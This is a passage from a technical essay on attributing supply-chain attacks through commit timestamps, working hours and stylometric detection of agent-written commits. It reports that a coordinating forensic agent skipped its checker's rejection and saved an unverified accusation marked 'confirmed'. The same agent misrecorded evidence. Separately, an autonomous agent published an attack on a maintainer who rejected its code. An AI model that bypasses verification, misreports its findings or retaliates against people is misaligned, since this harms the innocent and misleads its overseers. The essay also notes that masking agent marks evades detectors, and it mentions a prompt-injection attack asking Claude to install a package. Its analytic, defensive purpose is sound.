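RAPTOR's first report wrongly named Khan, with "HIGH" confidence, as the person behind the malicious release. Khan had supposedly done it as a demonstration after Cline ignored private warnings.

The transcript shows how the mistake happened. One agent proposed the theory, and another, whose job was to check it, rejected it. The proposal cited six pieces of evidence that did not exist and mistook the person who had reported the flaw for the person who had exploited it. The checker also rejected a second draft, which set out three competing explanations, because the new evidence was missing from the main file. The coordinating agent then merged the files, wrote a third draft that blamed Khan again, and saved it under a name ending in "confirmed" without sending it back to the checker. RAPTOR's *OSS Forensics* says the system verifies all evidence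 against the original sources before reporting. There was still no verification report at the second check, and the transcript shows no later verification before the first report.

The third draft's arguments were weak in any case. It cited the harmless payload, which a stranger could also have chosen, and the short exposure, which was short because Cline's team responded. It also cited the credit to Khan in Cline's security advisory, but Cline would credit whoever had reported the flaw. Finally, it cited the disappearance of the glthub-actions account, but attackers also lose or delete their accounts.

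The one real resemblance was a made-up package name, "cline-agent-helper", which the attacker's issue asked Claude to install and Khan's tests had also used. Those tests had been visible in a public copy of Cline's repository since 2 January, so the match is as consistent with copying as with a single author. Bargury concluded that the attacker had probably found the tests there, which would also explain how the attack came 12 days before Khan's post.

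The first public account, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, said that the tool had "nailed it". An edit the same day added that Khan had identified the test accounts gcbrun and Dev11940518 as their own. Khan also denied owning glthub-actions.

The two parties' test infrastructure still needed sorting out. Both had used Burp Collaborator, a service that provides a web address and logs any machine that contacts it, so that a tester can see whether an injected command ran. The first report had listed Khan's address among the signs of the attack. A later version assigned a different address to the attacker, and Bargury asked whether that one also came from Khan's blog. As the *Claude Code transcript* records, the agent then searched the evidence for both:

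- Khan's address was in a commit that gcbrun had made on 2 January.
- The other address was in a comment of 26 January in a repository belonging to glthub-actions, which GH Archive had preserved.

The revised report listed the two sets of accounts and addresses separately. Tracing each item to its original record was the right correction and would have prevented the confusion if done at the start. The separation does not prove that two people were involved, because one tester can create any number of addresses and accounts. It also relies on Khan's own statement, which would be weak evidence by itself. However, investigators found nothing connecting Khan to glthub-actions, and Khan's post had pointed to signs of another intruder before the malicious release.

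The agent also introduced errors when it saved the evidence. Its copies of key GH Archive events list the account as "unknown", although the original events name it. One summary put the malicious release at 18:26 UTC, but the millisecond timestamp in the npm record converts to 11:26 UTC, which agrees with Cline's advisory. A seven-hour error could ruin an analysis of someone's working hours, so investigators should keep the raw records alongside any summary.

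It is still uncertain who published version 2.3.0. Cline told Khan that after the February disclosure it had deleted the wrong npm key, leaving the exposed one working. In the transcript, the revised report gave low confidence to the claim that glthub-actions had used that key, because there was no direct evidence. The version Bargury published the next day attributed the whole attack, including the release, to that account with high confidence. But the account's last recorded activity was on 31 January, and on 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. npm's internal logs might show where the publisher connected from, but they are not public.

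## Reading working hours from timestamps

Most records an investigator secures include a timestamp, and analysts of state-backed intrusions have long used these to estimate where an intruder lives. The method is easy to apply to open-source sabotage because anyone can download a public project's commits. Coding agents make it less reliable because their active hours may not match any person's working hours.

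### From timestamps to a time zone

Git stores each date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, plus the local time zone's offset from UTC, such as +0800. Git verifies neither value, but faking the seconds takes more work than faking the offset, because every commit needs a plausible invented time. Analysts therefore usually start by ignoring the offset and putting all times in UTC.

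Investigators also have to choose which date to use. A rebase normally preserves the author date but changes the committer date to the time of the rebase. The platform's upload time is harder to falsify than either, but a developer who commits all day may upload only once, in the evening. A change that appears on two branches should count once. Imported history can also mislead. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018), a study that included the Apache projects, found many old commits with no time-zone information. For each Apache project, it used only the commits from the first non-UTC one onwards, because that was the first commit clearly made after the import.

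The analyst then plots the commits by hour and weekday. A regular job shows up as a block of eight to ten busy hours, perhaps with a dip for lunch, and sleep shows up as an empty stretch. The analyst can work out an offset from UTC by assuming that the block starts at 8 or 9 a.m. local time. If the block moves by an hour in spring and autumn, the person probably lives somewhere that observes daylight saving time, which China does not.

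Rest days and holidays can help tell apart countries that share a time zone. A week without commits at Lunar New Year fits Shanghai better than Perth, though both are on UTC+8. But there are few public holidays in a year, and people also stop work for a week for other reasons, such as illness.

Even a correct time zone narrows the search very little. Roughly a fifth of the world's population lives on UTC+8, so even certainty that the culprit lives there gives a likelihood ratio of only about 5 for a suspect in that zone, compared with a random person anywhere in the world.

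### Two groups that kept office hours

FireEye's *APT 28* (2014) applied the method to malware from a group that the security firm believed was sponsored by the Russian government. Each of FireEye's 140 samples contained a compile time, which the compiler records when it builds a program. Over 89% of these times fell between 04:00 and 14:00 UTC, and over 96% fell between Monday and Friday. If the times were spread evenly across the week, 42% would fall in that ten-hour window and 71% on those five days.

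The window runs from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in UTC+4, which was Moscow's offset for most of the period. Georgia, whose interior ministry was one of the group's targets, is also on UTC+4, so the hours alone aren't enough to tell the attackers from their victims. FireEye also relied on the choice of targets and on Russian language settings, which appeared in 59 of the 103 samples that contained language data.

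A percentage covering seven years can also hide a change in working hours. One table in the report gives compile times for 11 versions of the group's downloader. Four, all from 2014, fall between 15:18 and 16:42 UTC, which was evening in Moscow. Two others have the same compile time to the second, so they probably came from a single build and should count once. Eleven samples are too few to show that the group changed its hours.

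The timing evidence against APT1, a Chinese group, came from logins that investigators observed. Between January 2011 and January 2013, the security firm Mandiant confirmed 1,905 remote-desktop logins by the group to computers it used as stepping stones. In 97% of the sessions, the intruder used a Simplified Chinese keyboard layout, according to the excerpt in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*. Mandiant's 2013 report did not analyse the time of day, as Security Affairs pointed out, but FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, released that analysis in 2014. The logins closely matched a Chinese public-sector week of Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with about two hours for lunch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*.

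An intruder could still log in at misleading hours, but would have to be at the keyboard then or automate the logins, whereas changing a compile time only means editing a field in a file. In the APT1 case, the hours also came last, after Mandiant had traced the group to Shanghai by other means. Google Cloud similarly says the hours of another group, APT40, are "probably" centred on UTC+8, and supports this with evidence such as an internet address in Hainan.

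Timestamps sometimes reflect the victim's working hours instead of the attacker's. *System Time Discovery*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists ComRAT, malware that checked the infected computer's clock so that it could run during the victim's office hours, 9 to 5, Monday to Friday.

### Time zones and working hours in XZ Utils

Jia Tan, the persona behind the XZ Utils backdoor, left more than two years of public commits, nearly all with the time zone offset +0800. In the security mailing list thread *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) counted 676 author dates at +0800, ten at +0300 and four at +0200. Where Jia Tan was the committer, 690 dates were at +0800 and four at +0200.

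Colomar suspected that the stray dates revealed where the attacker was really based. The +0300 dates fell in summer time and the +0200 dates in winter, which fits a country that changes its clocks. Colomar guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel. One commit had an author date at +0300, and another had a committer date at +0800 89 minutes later. Nobody could have travelled between those zones in that time, so Colomar suggested that at least two people were using the account.

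The stray offsets fit many other countries equally well. A list that Colomar posted the same day included Finland, Greece, Ukraine and Egypt.

The explanation fell apart two days later. Bachmeyer (2024), replying in the same thread, had posted a script that extracted the UTC seconds from every commit and ignored the zones. Using it, Colomar found that the four +0200 committer dates belonged to commits by Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer. Jia Tan had rebased them with a Git option that copies the author date into the committer date, so Collin's clock ended up beside Jia Tan's name. One pair of commits shows how this happened:

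| | Author | Author date | Committer | Committer date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lasse Collin | 5 March 2024, 23:21:26 +0200 | Lasse Collin | 5 March 2024, 23:23:16 +0200 |
| Rebased copy | Lasse Collin | 5 March 2024, 23:21:26 +0200 | Jia Tan | 5 March 2024, 23:21:26 +0200 |

If the copy's committer date were real, Jia Tan would have rebased the commit almost two minutes before Collin made it.

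Colomar concluded that Jia Tan had consistently used +0800, but the correction covered only the committer dates. Bachmeyer remarked that the "red herring" had already received quite a bit of press by then. The 14 stray author dates come from ten changes, four of which appear twice. Collin's clock may explain these dates too. If Collin created a commit and credited Jia Tan as its author, Git would normally have taken the author date from Collin's machine. That would also explain the 89-minute gap without any travel or shared account.

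Bachmeyer's own analysis found that about 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell in the five hours from noon UTC. Without 2024, when the attacker seemed to be rushing to finish the backdoor, the figure was about 91%. Activity stopped abruptly at 17:00 UTC, which Bachmeyer interpreted as the end of an office day. But a five-hour block does not fix the time zone, because the answer depends on what kind of day the analyst assumes:

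| Zone | Local time of the block | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| UTC−3 (Argentina, most of Brazil) | 09:00–14:00 | Start of an office day |
| UTC+2 (Finland or Israel in winter) | 14:00–19:00 | Afternoon work |
| UTC+8 (China, Singapore) | 20:00–01:00 | A volunteer's evenings after a day job |

Bachmeyer preferred the explanation of an office that started at 9 a.m. in UTC−3, but admitted that places on that side of the Atlantic seemed unlikely bases for such an operation. The last row is at least as natural for an open-source contributor and matches the offset Jia Tan claimed, but it is also the conclusion a careful attacker would want investigators to reach.

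Rest days didn't settle the question. Bachmeyer found that Jia Tan mostly took Sundays off and often worked late on what seemed to be Friday night. He took this as evidence against Israel, where Sunday is a working day and the Sabbath begins on Friday evening. The pattern is fairly good evidence that Jia Tan didn't observe the Sabbath, but weaker evidence against Israel as a whole.

*Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reports that the malicious commits of 23–26 February and 8–9 March 2024 fell well outside Jia Tan's usual hours. It suggests that a second party may have used the account, that the attacker was in a hurry, or that part of a team needed to work without interruption.

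The release dates are consistent with haste as the reason for the unusual hours. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the releases of the two backdoored versions to 24 February and 9 March, within the two periods of unusual hours. It dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January, so a search limited to the unusual hours in February and March would have missed the start of the attack.

In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) plotted all of Jia Tan's commits and found that some harmless ones also came at unusual hours, for instance in January 2023. They concluded that the timing alone might not have looked anomalous.

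Bachmeyer called the working hours "probably a weak indicator" and expected false positives, and later suggested combining them with other traits, such as pressure on a maintainer to accept a newcomer. The signal's strength depends on how many innocent developers have the same pattern, which nobody in the thread had measured. However, Colomar started running the script on projects whose developers' habits were familiar, a sensible check before applying the method to a stranger.

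### A test for daily rhythm

It's easy to see a working day in a plot of random times. The Rayleigh test checks for a daily rhythm by treating the day as a circle. Each hour is 15 degrees, so 06:00 is at 90 degrees and 18:00 is at 270. The analyst represents every commit as an arrow of length 1 pointing at its time and takes the average of the arrows. The length of that average, R, is 1 if all the commits came at the same time of day and near 0 if they were spread evenly around the clock. For n independent commits with no rhythm, the probability of getting an R at least as large as the observed one is roughly

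p ≈ exp(−nR²)

Suppose an account made eight commits, at 12:00, 13:00, 13:00, 14:00, 15:00, 16:00, 16:00 and 22:00 UTC. The cosines of their angles add up to −4.64 and the sines to −3.96. The combined arrow has a length of √(4.64² + 3.96²) ≈ 6.10, and dividing by eight gives R ≈ 0.76. This makes nR² about 4.65 and p about 0.01. The arrow points to 14:42 UTC, the centre of the account's commit times.

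With a single commit, R is always 1, because one arrow is its own average. The formula gives p = 0.37 whether the commit was made at noon or at 4 a.m. This approximation is poor for such a small sample. The exact value is 1, so one commit provides no evidence of a rhythm.

An analyst can compare one commit with the working hours already established from other commits, but this usually gives only weak evidence. Suppose that 85% of Jia Tan's commits were spread evenly over the five busy hours and the rest over the other 19. A commit by someone who worked evenly around the clock would then be about five times as likely to fall in the 4 a.m. UTC hour as one by Jia Tan. Several such commits in one night would add little, because they would probably have the same cause.

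To get p below 0.05, an analyst needs about 3/R² commits. Under the same assumption about Jia Tan, R is about 0.75, so six independent commits would be enough. With a weak rhythm of R = 0.1, the analyst would need about 300.

The test assumes independent observations, and commits from the same session are not independent. Thirty commits from one long evening give an R close to 1 and a very small p, but they show only that someone was working that evening. Counting one commit per session or per day avoids most of this problem.

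The test is also designed to detect a single peak. Someone who makes half their commits at 9 a.m. and half at 9 p.m. has an R of 0, because the arrows cancel. The same is true of a job that runs every six hours. A chi-square test, which compares the count in each hour with an even spread, would detect both patterns.

A strong rhythm may not mean that a person wrote all the commits. Suppose a developer whose commits have an R of 0.75 shares an account with an agent that works at all hours. If each makes 100 commits, the combined R falls to about 0.375, but p is still less than one in a billion, so the developer's daily rhythm remains clear.

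### What determines an agent's hours

An agent's timestamps depend on when it is started, whether by a prompt, a schedule or an event such as a new comment. This stops being true once the agent has enough work to continue unattended.

An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun provides an example of unattended work. In February 2026 it submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in.

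Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is strong evidence against one person typing everything by hand. But when the article appeared, the activity would still have looked like a person working through the night, and the hours became informative only once the agent kept going. The hours also can't show whether the operator intervened, since a short instruction in the eighth hour would have left no gap in the activity. Shambaugh said it remained unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

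The most useful measurement for a case like this is the longest break in activity. The Rayleigh test can falsely indicate a daily rhythm because 59 hours is two full days plus 11 hours, so some hours of the day are covered three times and the rest only twice. Four hundred evenly spaced actions over 59 hours give an R of about 0.13 and a p of about 0.001. Restricting the data to the first 48 hours removes the effect.

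Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but did not trust the result. Much of the activity was replies, so the plot seemed to reflect when people in the United States were awake and writing to the agent. An investigator who inferred a time zone from it might have found that of the agent's correspondents instead of its operator's.

The operator later came forward and said, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that they gave the agent very little daily guidance. They had told it to create scheduled reminders to check for mentions and look for repositories. The timing of some of its activity therefore depended on the schedule or on other people's actions, and those timestamps would not reveal when the operator was awake.

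Most coding agents probably stay closer to their operators' hours, because people still use them intermittently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measured the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on 11 June 2026, the median user had it running for 2.5 hours that day. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Usage outside the company was much lower. These figures are daily totals and do not show what time of day the agents ran.

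*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits containing AI-involved code fell outside working hours, slightly more than for human code. If commits were spread evenly around the clock, well over half would fall outside an ordinary working day, so most of this code seems to follow its developers' schedules. However, the study covers all kinds of AI assistance, and the out-of-hours share may be higher for agents that run alone.

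A week of activity without a break long enough for sleep strongly suggests automation, or several people sharing an account. Activity during ordinary office hours is weak evidence of whether a person or an agent wrote the code, because an agent prompted during those hours produces the same pattern. The hours may still help to locate the operator if the agent works only when prompted.

### Posting intervals on Moltbook

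Much of the detailed data on agents' timing comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, software with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals to carry out a list of tasks. In principle, the regular timing should make a scheduled agent easy to distinguish from one that a person prompts whenever they like.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested the idea with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Perfectly regular posting scores 0, and posting at random times scores about 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

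But software can also produce irregular timing. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours, with no human involved, and publishes five posts one minute apart, four of the intervals last one minute and the fifth lasts 236 minutes. The mean is then 48 minutes and the standard deviation is 94, so the score is almost 2, well inside the human-influenced range.

Many of Moltbook's busiest agents behaved like this. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of the study. Ninety-nine were irregular by its measure, a coefficient of at least 0.7. Yet they typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. These results show that an irregular account can be fully automated, but the scores are not directly comparable with Li's, because Li counted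 only posts and Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments.

Li did not know the true status of any account, and relied on an outage to validate the method. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and every operator had to log their agent in again. Li reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, and takes this as confirmation that people were running them. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the following days to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation.

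The dates of the outage are also doubtful. Li describes it as lasting 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Those times would put the site offline for all of 2 February, when *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) counted 7,899 posts. The outage therefore only weakly supports the classification.

Price and colleagues looked instead at the time of day. Six peak hours contained 54.8% of the 20,040 posts they collected, whereas an even spread would put 25% there. A chi-square test overwhelmingly rejected an even spread. Nearly a third of the posts came between 15:00 and 17:00 UTC, which is late morning on the US east coast.

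The peak doesn't show that each agent had a daily rhythm. About 39% of the posts came from 2 February alone, so a few busy hours that day could account for much of it. The median account was active for only two and a half minutes in total. Accounts like these probably posted soon after someone set the agent up, so the peak may largely reflect when people were awake and trying out the new site.

Timing may be more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had produced about a third of the comments in the study's early data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Agents reacting separately to a new post could also produce short gaps, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment typically arrived within a minute. But these four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post,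 so repeated gaps of a few seconds are harder to explain as coincidence. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although their comments varied enough that several operators remained possible. An investigator could look for similar gaps between accounts that submit or approve changes in the same repositories, using the times recorded by the platform rather than the dates in the commits.

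## Deciding whether a person or an agent wrote the change

Commit times can reveal an account that is active around the clock, but only over many commits, and an investigator may have just one suspicious commit. The investigator can still use stylometry, which means looking for an author's habits, on both the code and the commit message. Researchers developed stylometry to tell people apart. Telling people from agents can be difficult even with only two possible answers, because millions of people write code, with different habits, and an agent often edits files whose style somebody else set.

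### How code stylometry identifies people

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) showed in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* that the method could pick one programmer out of more than a thousand. They took about 120,000 measurements of each program. Some describe layout, such as whether the programmer indents with tabs or spaces and puts an opening brace on its own line. Others describe word choice, including names and the frequency of each keyword. The rest come from the abstract syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest inside one another. For example, an "if" statement is a node with a condition and some instructions below it. Spacing and comments do not affect the tree. The most informative measurements counted how often one kind of node sat directly below another.

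The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees, each of which votes for a programmer. It was trained on eight programs by each person and tested on a ninth. The programs averaged 70 lines and came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. Using the same problems matters because a classifier trained on ordinary projects could succeed by learning that Alice writes network code and Bob writes menus.

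The forest was right 95% of the time with 250 programmers who had all solved the same nine problems. Its accuracy was 98% when the programs came from a mix of contest years, and about 93% with 1,600 programmers. In a test with 62 programmers, removing the syntax measurements lowered accuracy from 99% to 88%.

In those tests the true author was always among the candidates. An investigator is more likely to have one suspect and many unknown alternatives. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues simulated this by training the forest to separate one programmer from a mixture of eight others, then giving it files by that programmer and by a stranger. It attributed all of the programmer's files to the programmer, but also 18% of the stranger's. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.6, which is useful but far weaker evidence than a reader might expect from "98% accuracy".

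### Accuracy in shared projects

Contest entries are complete programs that one person writes from scratch. In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) tested attribution without those conditions. Their models matched code from 40 single-author Java projects to the right developer with about 98% accuracy. They then tried to attribute individual methods (named blocks of code) to 21 developers of IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool with hundreds of contributors.

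Accuracy was 48% when the training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders, and 22% when they had to come from different parts of the project. Guessing among 21 people would give about 5%, so personal style accounted for some of the accuracy, but much of the original 98% probably came from recognising the project. Accuracy also dropped more than threefold between the nearest and the most distant periods, although changes in the project itself may explain part of that.

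Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, used a random forest to attribute fragments of jointly written GitHub files to 106 programmers. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines, and the model attributed about 73% of them correctly. Pooling the results for 15 fragments by the same person raised accuracy to 99%. However, the researchers did not separate the parts of a project used for training from those used for testing, so similarities within a project may have raised accuracy. Pooling also requires fragments that share an author, so if a developer and an agent use one account, an investigator who pools its commits would be averaging results from two authors.

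A more recent approach also uses the commit message. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a neural network on Linux kernel commits to decide whether two commits have the same author. On developers who were not in its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.907 using only the code, 0.931 using only the message and 0.932 using both. In small commits, the message was much more informative than the code.

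They also used the network to look for commits that did not fit an account's earlier work. In 2021, an intruder impersonated maintainers of the programming language PHP and made two forged commits. The network ranked the 26,680 commits in PHP's history, and a reviewer working down the ranking would have found both forged commits after checking 274 harmless ones.

When a developer starts using a coding agent, the style of the account's commits changes, and an impersonation detector could reasonably flag this innocent change. Ravich and Fire did not identify or remove AI-assisted commits, so nobody knows how much those commits affected their results.

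### Recognising generated code

Other researchers try to detect whether a language model wrote a given piece of code, without identifying the individual author. SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, provides a common test. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), competitors trained their detectors on 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Python and Java. The test added five other languages, along with research and production code.

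Studies in this field usually report F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Macro F1 averages the scores for the human and machine classes. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) scored 0.993 on familiar material and 0.845 on the competition test, where it recognised 94% of the machine-written samples but labelled 24% of the human ones as machine-written. A flag from it therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If 5.9% of samples were machine-written, as in the commits Horikawa and colleagues studied, only about one flag in five would be correct.

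Other detectors do much worse on unfamiliar code. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.789 for its system and 0.305 for the competition's baseline. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of standard detectors on code from 77 models. The average macro F1 was 0.63 for familiar languages and kinds of program, but about 0.20 for unfamiliar kinds of program. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test.

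Every sample that all the detectors misclassified in this test was human-written, so an investigator relying on them could wrongly blame an agent. Orel and colleagues looked for typical model habits in those samples, such as verbose comments, and found none. The code was unlike the human code in the training set.

In a separate test with four categories, the best detector classified 58% of hybrid samples, in which a model had completed or rewritten a person's code, as purely AI-written. Commits in real projects are often hybrids, and a yes-or-no detector cannot label them correctly.

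### Real commits without their agent marks

Horikawa and colleagues ran the largest test on real commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, covering three 15-month periods: before language-model assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026. The last period contained about 170,000 commits by five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) and 2.65 million commits labelled human. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the agent commits.

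The researchers identified the agents by their accounts or, for Claude Code, by its co-author trailer. They then removed attribution lines, generation notices and links to the tools, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained each detector on one group of repositories and tested it on commits from another, so it could not rely on patterns specific to a project.

Their best detector uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one commit but rare in others. A second detector, built from decision trees, uses 32 measurements such as message length, number of files and indentation. The last column is calculated from the published precision and the agents' 5.9% share.

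| Detector | AUC | Agent commits caught | Correct flags | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, message and code | 0.859 | 50% | 33% | 7.9 |
| Word weights, message only | 0.859 | 53% | 32% | 7.5 |
| Word weights, code only | 0.716 | 39% | 15% | 2.7 |
| Decision trees, 32 measurements | 0.792 | 47% | 18% | 3.6 |

The detector in the top row has a likelihood ratio of about 8. Out of 10,000 commits, it correctly flags about 293 commits by agents and wrongly flags about 590 by people.

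On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 labelled examples, about the same as the word weights (0.799). Logistic regression on the output of CodeBERT, a smaller model trained on code and text, reached 0.846. Given only the code, it scored 0.589, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Why the message matters more than the code

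In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues removed all measurements of the message, the AUC of the decision trees fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of measurements barely changed it. A detector that used only three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached an AUC of 0.789, so the other measurements added almost nothing.

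To control for these differences, the researchers paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, language and month. Both commits also had to fall in the same ranges for message length, lines changed and files changed. For Claude Code, the AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for the decision trees and from 0.860 to 0.600 for the word weights, or to 0.533 for the word weights with the code alone. Copilot remained somewhat easier to recognise, with an AUC of 0.692 for the decision trees and 0.737 for the word weights.

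The experiment does not explain why the code contains so little evidence of who wrote it, but one possible reason is that a commit usually changes part of an existing program. The task determines much of what the new lines must do, the surrounding files supply names and conventions, and automatic formatting may remove remaining differences in layout. A model that follows those conventions well will write code similar to that of the people who set them. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) offers some correlational support for this. Repositories with detected language-model commits used longer names, but they also tended to follow each programming language's usual naming patterns more closely.

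A commit message has far fewer constraints than code. A developer may write three words for colleagues who already know the context, while an agent tends to write a full summary. Ravich and Fire found the message more informative than the code for telling people apart. The message was also more informative for AgenTag, a detector that separates agent pull requests from human ones.

Message length is easy to change, so a detector that relies on it can misclassify people who explain every change carefully, as well as agents whose users have asked for short messages. It would tend to attribute the hypothetical backdoor titled "update test data" to a person because the message is only three words long.

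### How much a flag adds to a case

A flag from the detector has a likelihood ratio of 8, which is modest evidence. It is a little stronger than knowing for certain that a culprit lives in the UTC+8 time zone, which has a ratio of about 5. In a project where agents write a fifth of the commits, a flag raises the probability that an agent wrote the commit from 20% to about 66%. If the detector does not flag the commit, the ratio is about 0.54, and the probability falls only to about 12%. Neither result would justify naming an agent as the author without other evidence.

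Attributing a commit to an agent is not much safer when the commit is among the most suspicious-looking. Horikawa and colleagues found that only 32% of the 1% of commits scored highest by the decision trees came from agents.

The likelihood ratio of 8 is also an average over commits of every size. If an investigator is examining a long message in a project where people often write long messages too, the relevant comparison is with other long human messages, and the size-matched test gives an idea of how much evidence is left. If the detector's scores for agents and people follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.859 implies that a threshold that flags 6.3% of human commits will catch 50% of agent commits, which matches the observed result. For the matched Claude Code commits, where the AUC is 0.600, a threshold that flags the same share of human commits would catch only 12%, giving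 a likelihood ratio of about 2.

For the same reason, an investigator should not count the detector's flag and the message's length as two separate pieces of evidence. Commit times are more likely to add new evidence, because the detectors did not use them.

### Unfamiliar agents and later months

An investigator may face an agent that was absent from the detector's training data, perhaps one that its operator built privately. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving one agent out of training, along with every repository in which it appeared. The decision trees then reached an AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-weight detector, which was the best for known agents, had learned the vocabulary of particular products and did worse. Its AUC was 0.524 for Claude Code, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.630 for Copilot.

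The threshold for flagging a commit transferred even less well than the ranking. The researchers set it using the known agents, and at that threshold the decision trees caught 0.5% of Claude Code commits. Claude Code wrote 6.9% of the commits they flagged, compared with 6.0% of all commits in the test. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a flag was almost no evidence that Claude Code wrote the commit. A lack of training data does not seem to be the reason. The Claude Code test had the fewest agent commits to learn from, but cutting the other agents' training sets to the same size barely changed their results.

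Among the agents left out of training, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were easier to recognise, with AUCs of at least 0.89. But the test set had few commits from these three, and the training data included a great many long Claude Code messages. The detector may have recognised the three agents because their messages are similarly verbose.

Commits from known agents also change over time, which can make a detector less accurate. Horikawa and colleagues trained the decision trees on commits from June 2025 and tested them on each later month without retraining. For Copilot, the AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. A likely reason is that the detector relied partly on template text that merging pull requests left in Copilot's commit messages. The template's "Initial plan" line appeared in 26.3% of Copilot's messages in February 2026 but only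 8.8% by April, though the share later rose again.

For Claude Code, the frozen detector kept an AUC between 0.67 and 0.78 but never caught more than 9.1% of the agent's commits in any month. Its precision rose from 2.8% to 32% because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, which made even a random flag far more likely to be correct. Over the same period, the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from roughly 10 to about 4.

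Retraining helps some detectors. When the training data ran up to July 2026 instead of covering June 2025 alone, the AUC of the word weights for Claude Code in August rose from 0.631 to 0.801. The decision trees caught 18.5% of the commits instead of 7.5%, though each flag was about as strong as evidence as before. More recent data brought no clear gain for Copilot. An investigator therefore needs a detector tested on commits from around the date of the suspicious one, because an old detector's score can mislead even when the detector was trained on the same agent's commits.

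### Human commits that look more like agents' work

Human commits are becoming more like agents' commits in style. Across the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit message grew from seven words before language-model assistants to eight after they arrived and nine in the agent period, and the median human change grew from 16 lines to 21. The shifts are small but went the same way in most repositories. They also make detection harder. The decision trees reached an AUC of 0.841 when trained with human commits from before agents, and 0.792 when trained with current ones.

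*code_transformed* (2025) found that single-letter names and names ending in a digit, which most language models avoid, were becoming less common in Python code on GitHub. Developers may be picking up habits from the models, or accepting more of the models' suggestions. Some commits labelled human may also be unmarked agent work, so part of the apparent change in people's habits may come from the spread of agents.

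### Masked marks and hidden agents

All the agent commits that Horikawa and colleagues tested had carried a recognised mark until the researchers masked it, so they came from users who had left attribution on. Users who turn it off may also prefer shorter messages, edit the code more heavily or use agents for different work. A saboteur also has a reason to imitate the project's usual style. The researchers did not test anyone who was trying to avoid detection, so the likelihood ratio of 8 applies to agents whose users had left the marks in place.

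Masking can also miss some labels. In a sample of Copilot commits, 85% of the messages contained some kind of co-author trailer, compared with 6% of human messages. Leaving these trailers and the "Initial plan" lines in the text raised the word weights' AUC for size-matched Copilot commits from 0.737 to 0.907. Much of that higher score came from leftover labels, which a careful operator could delete.

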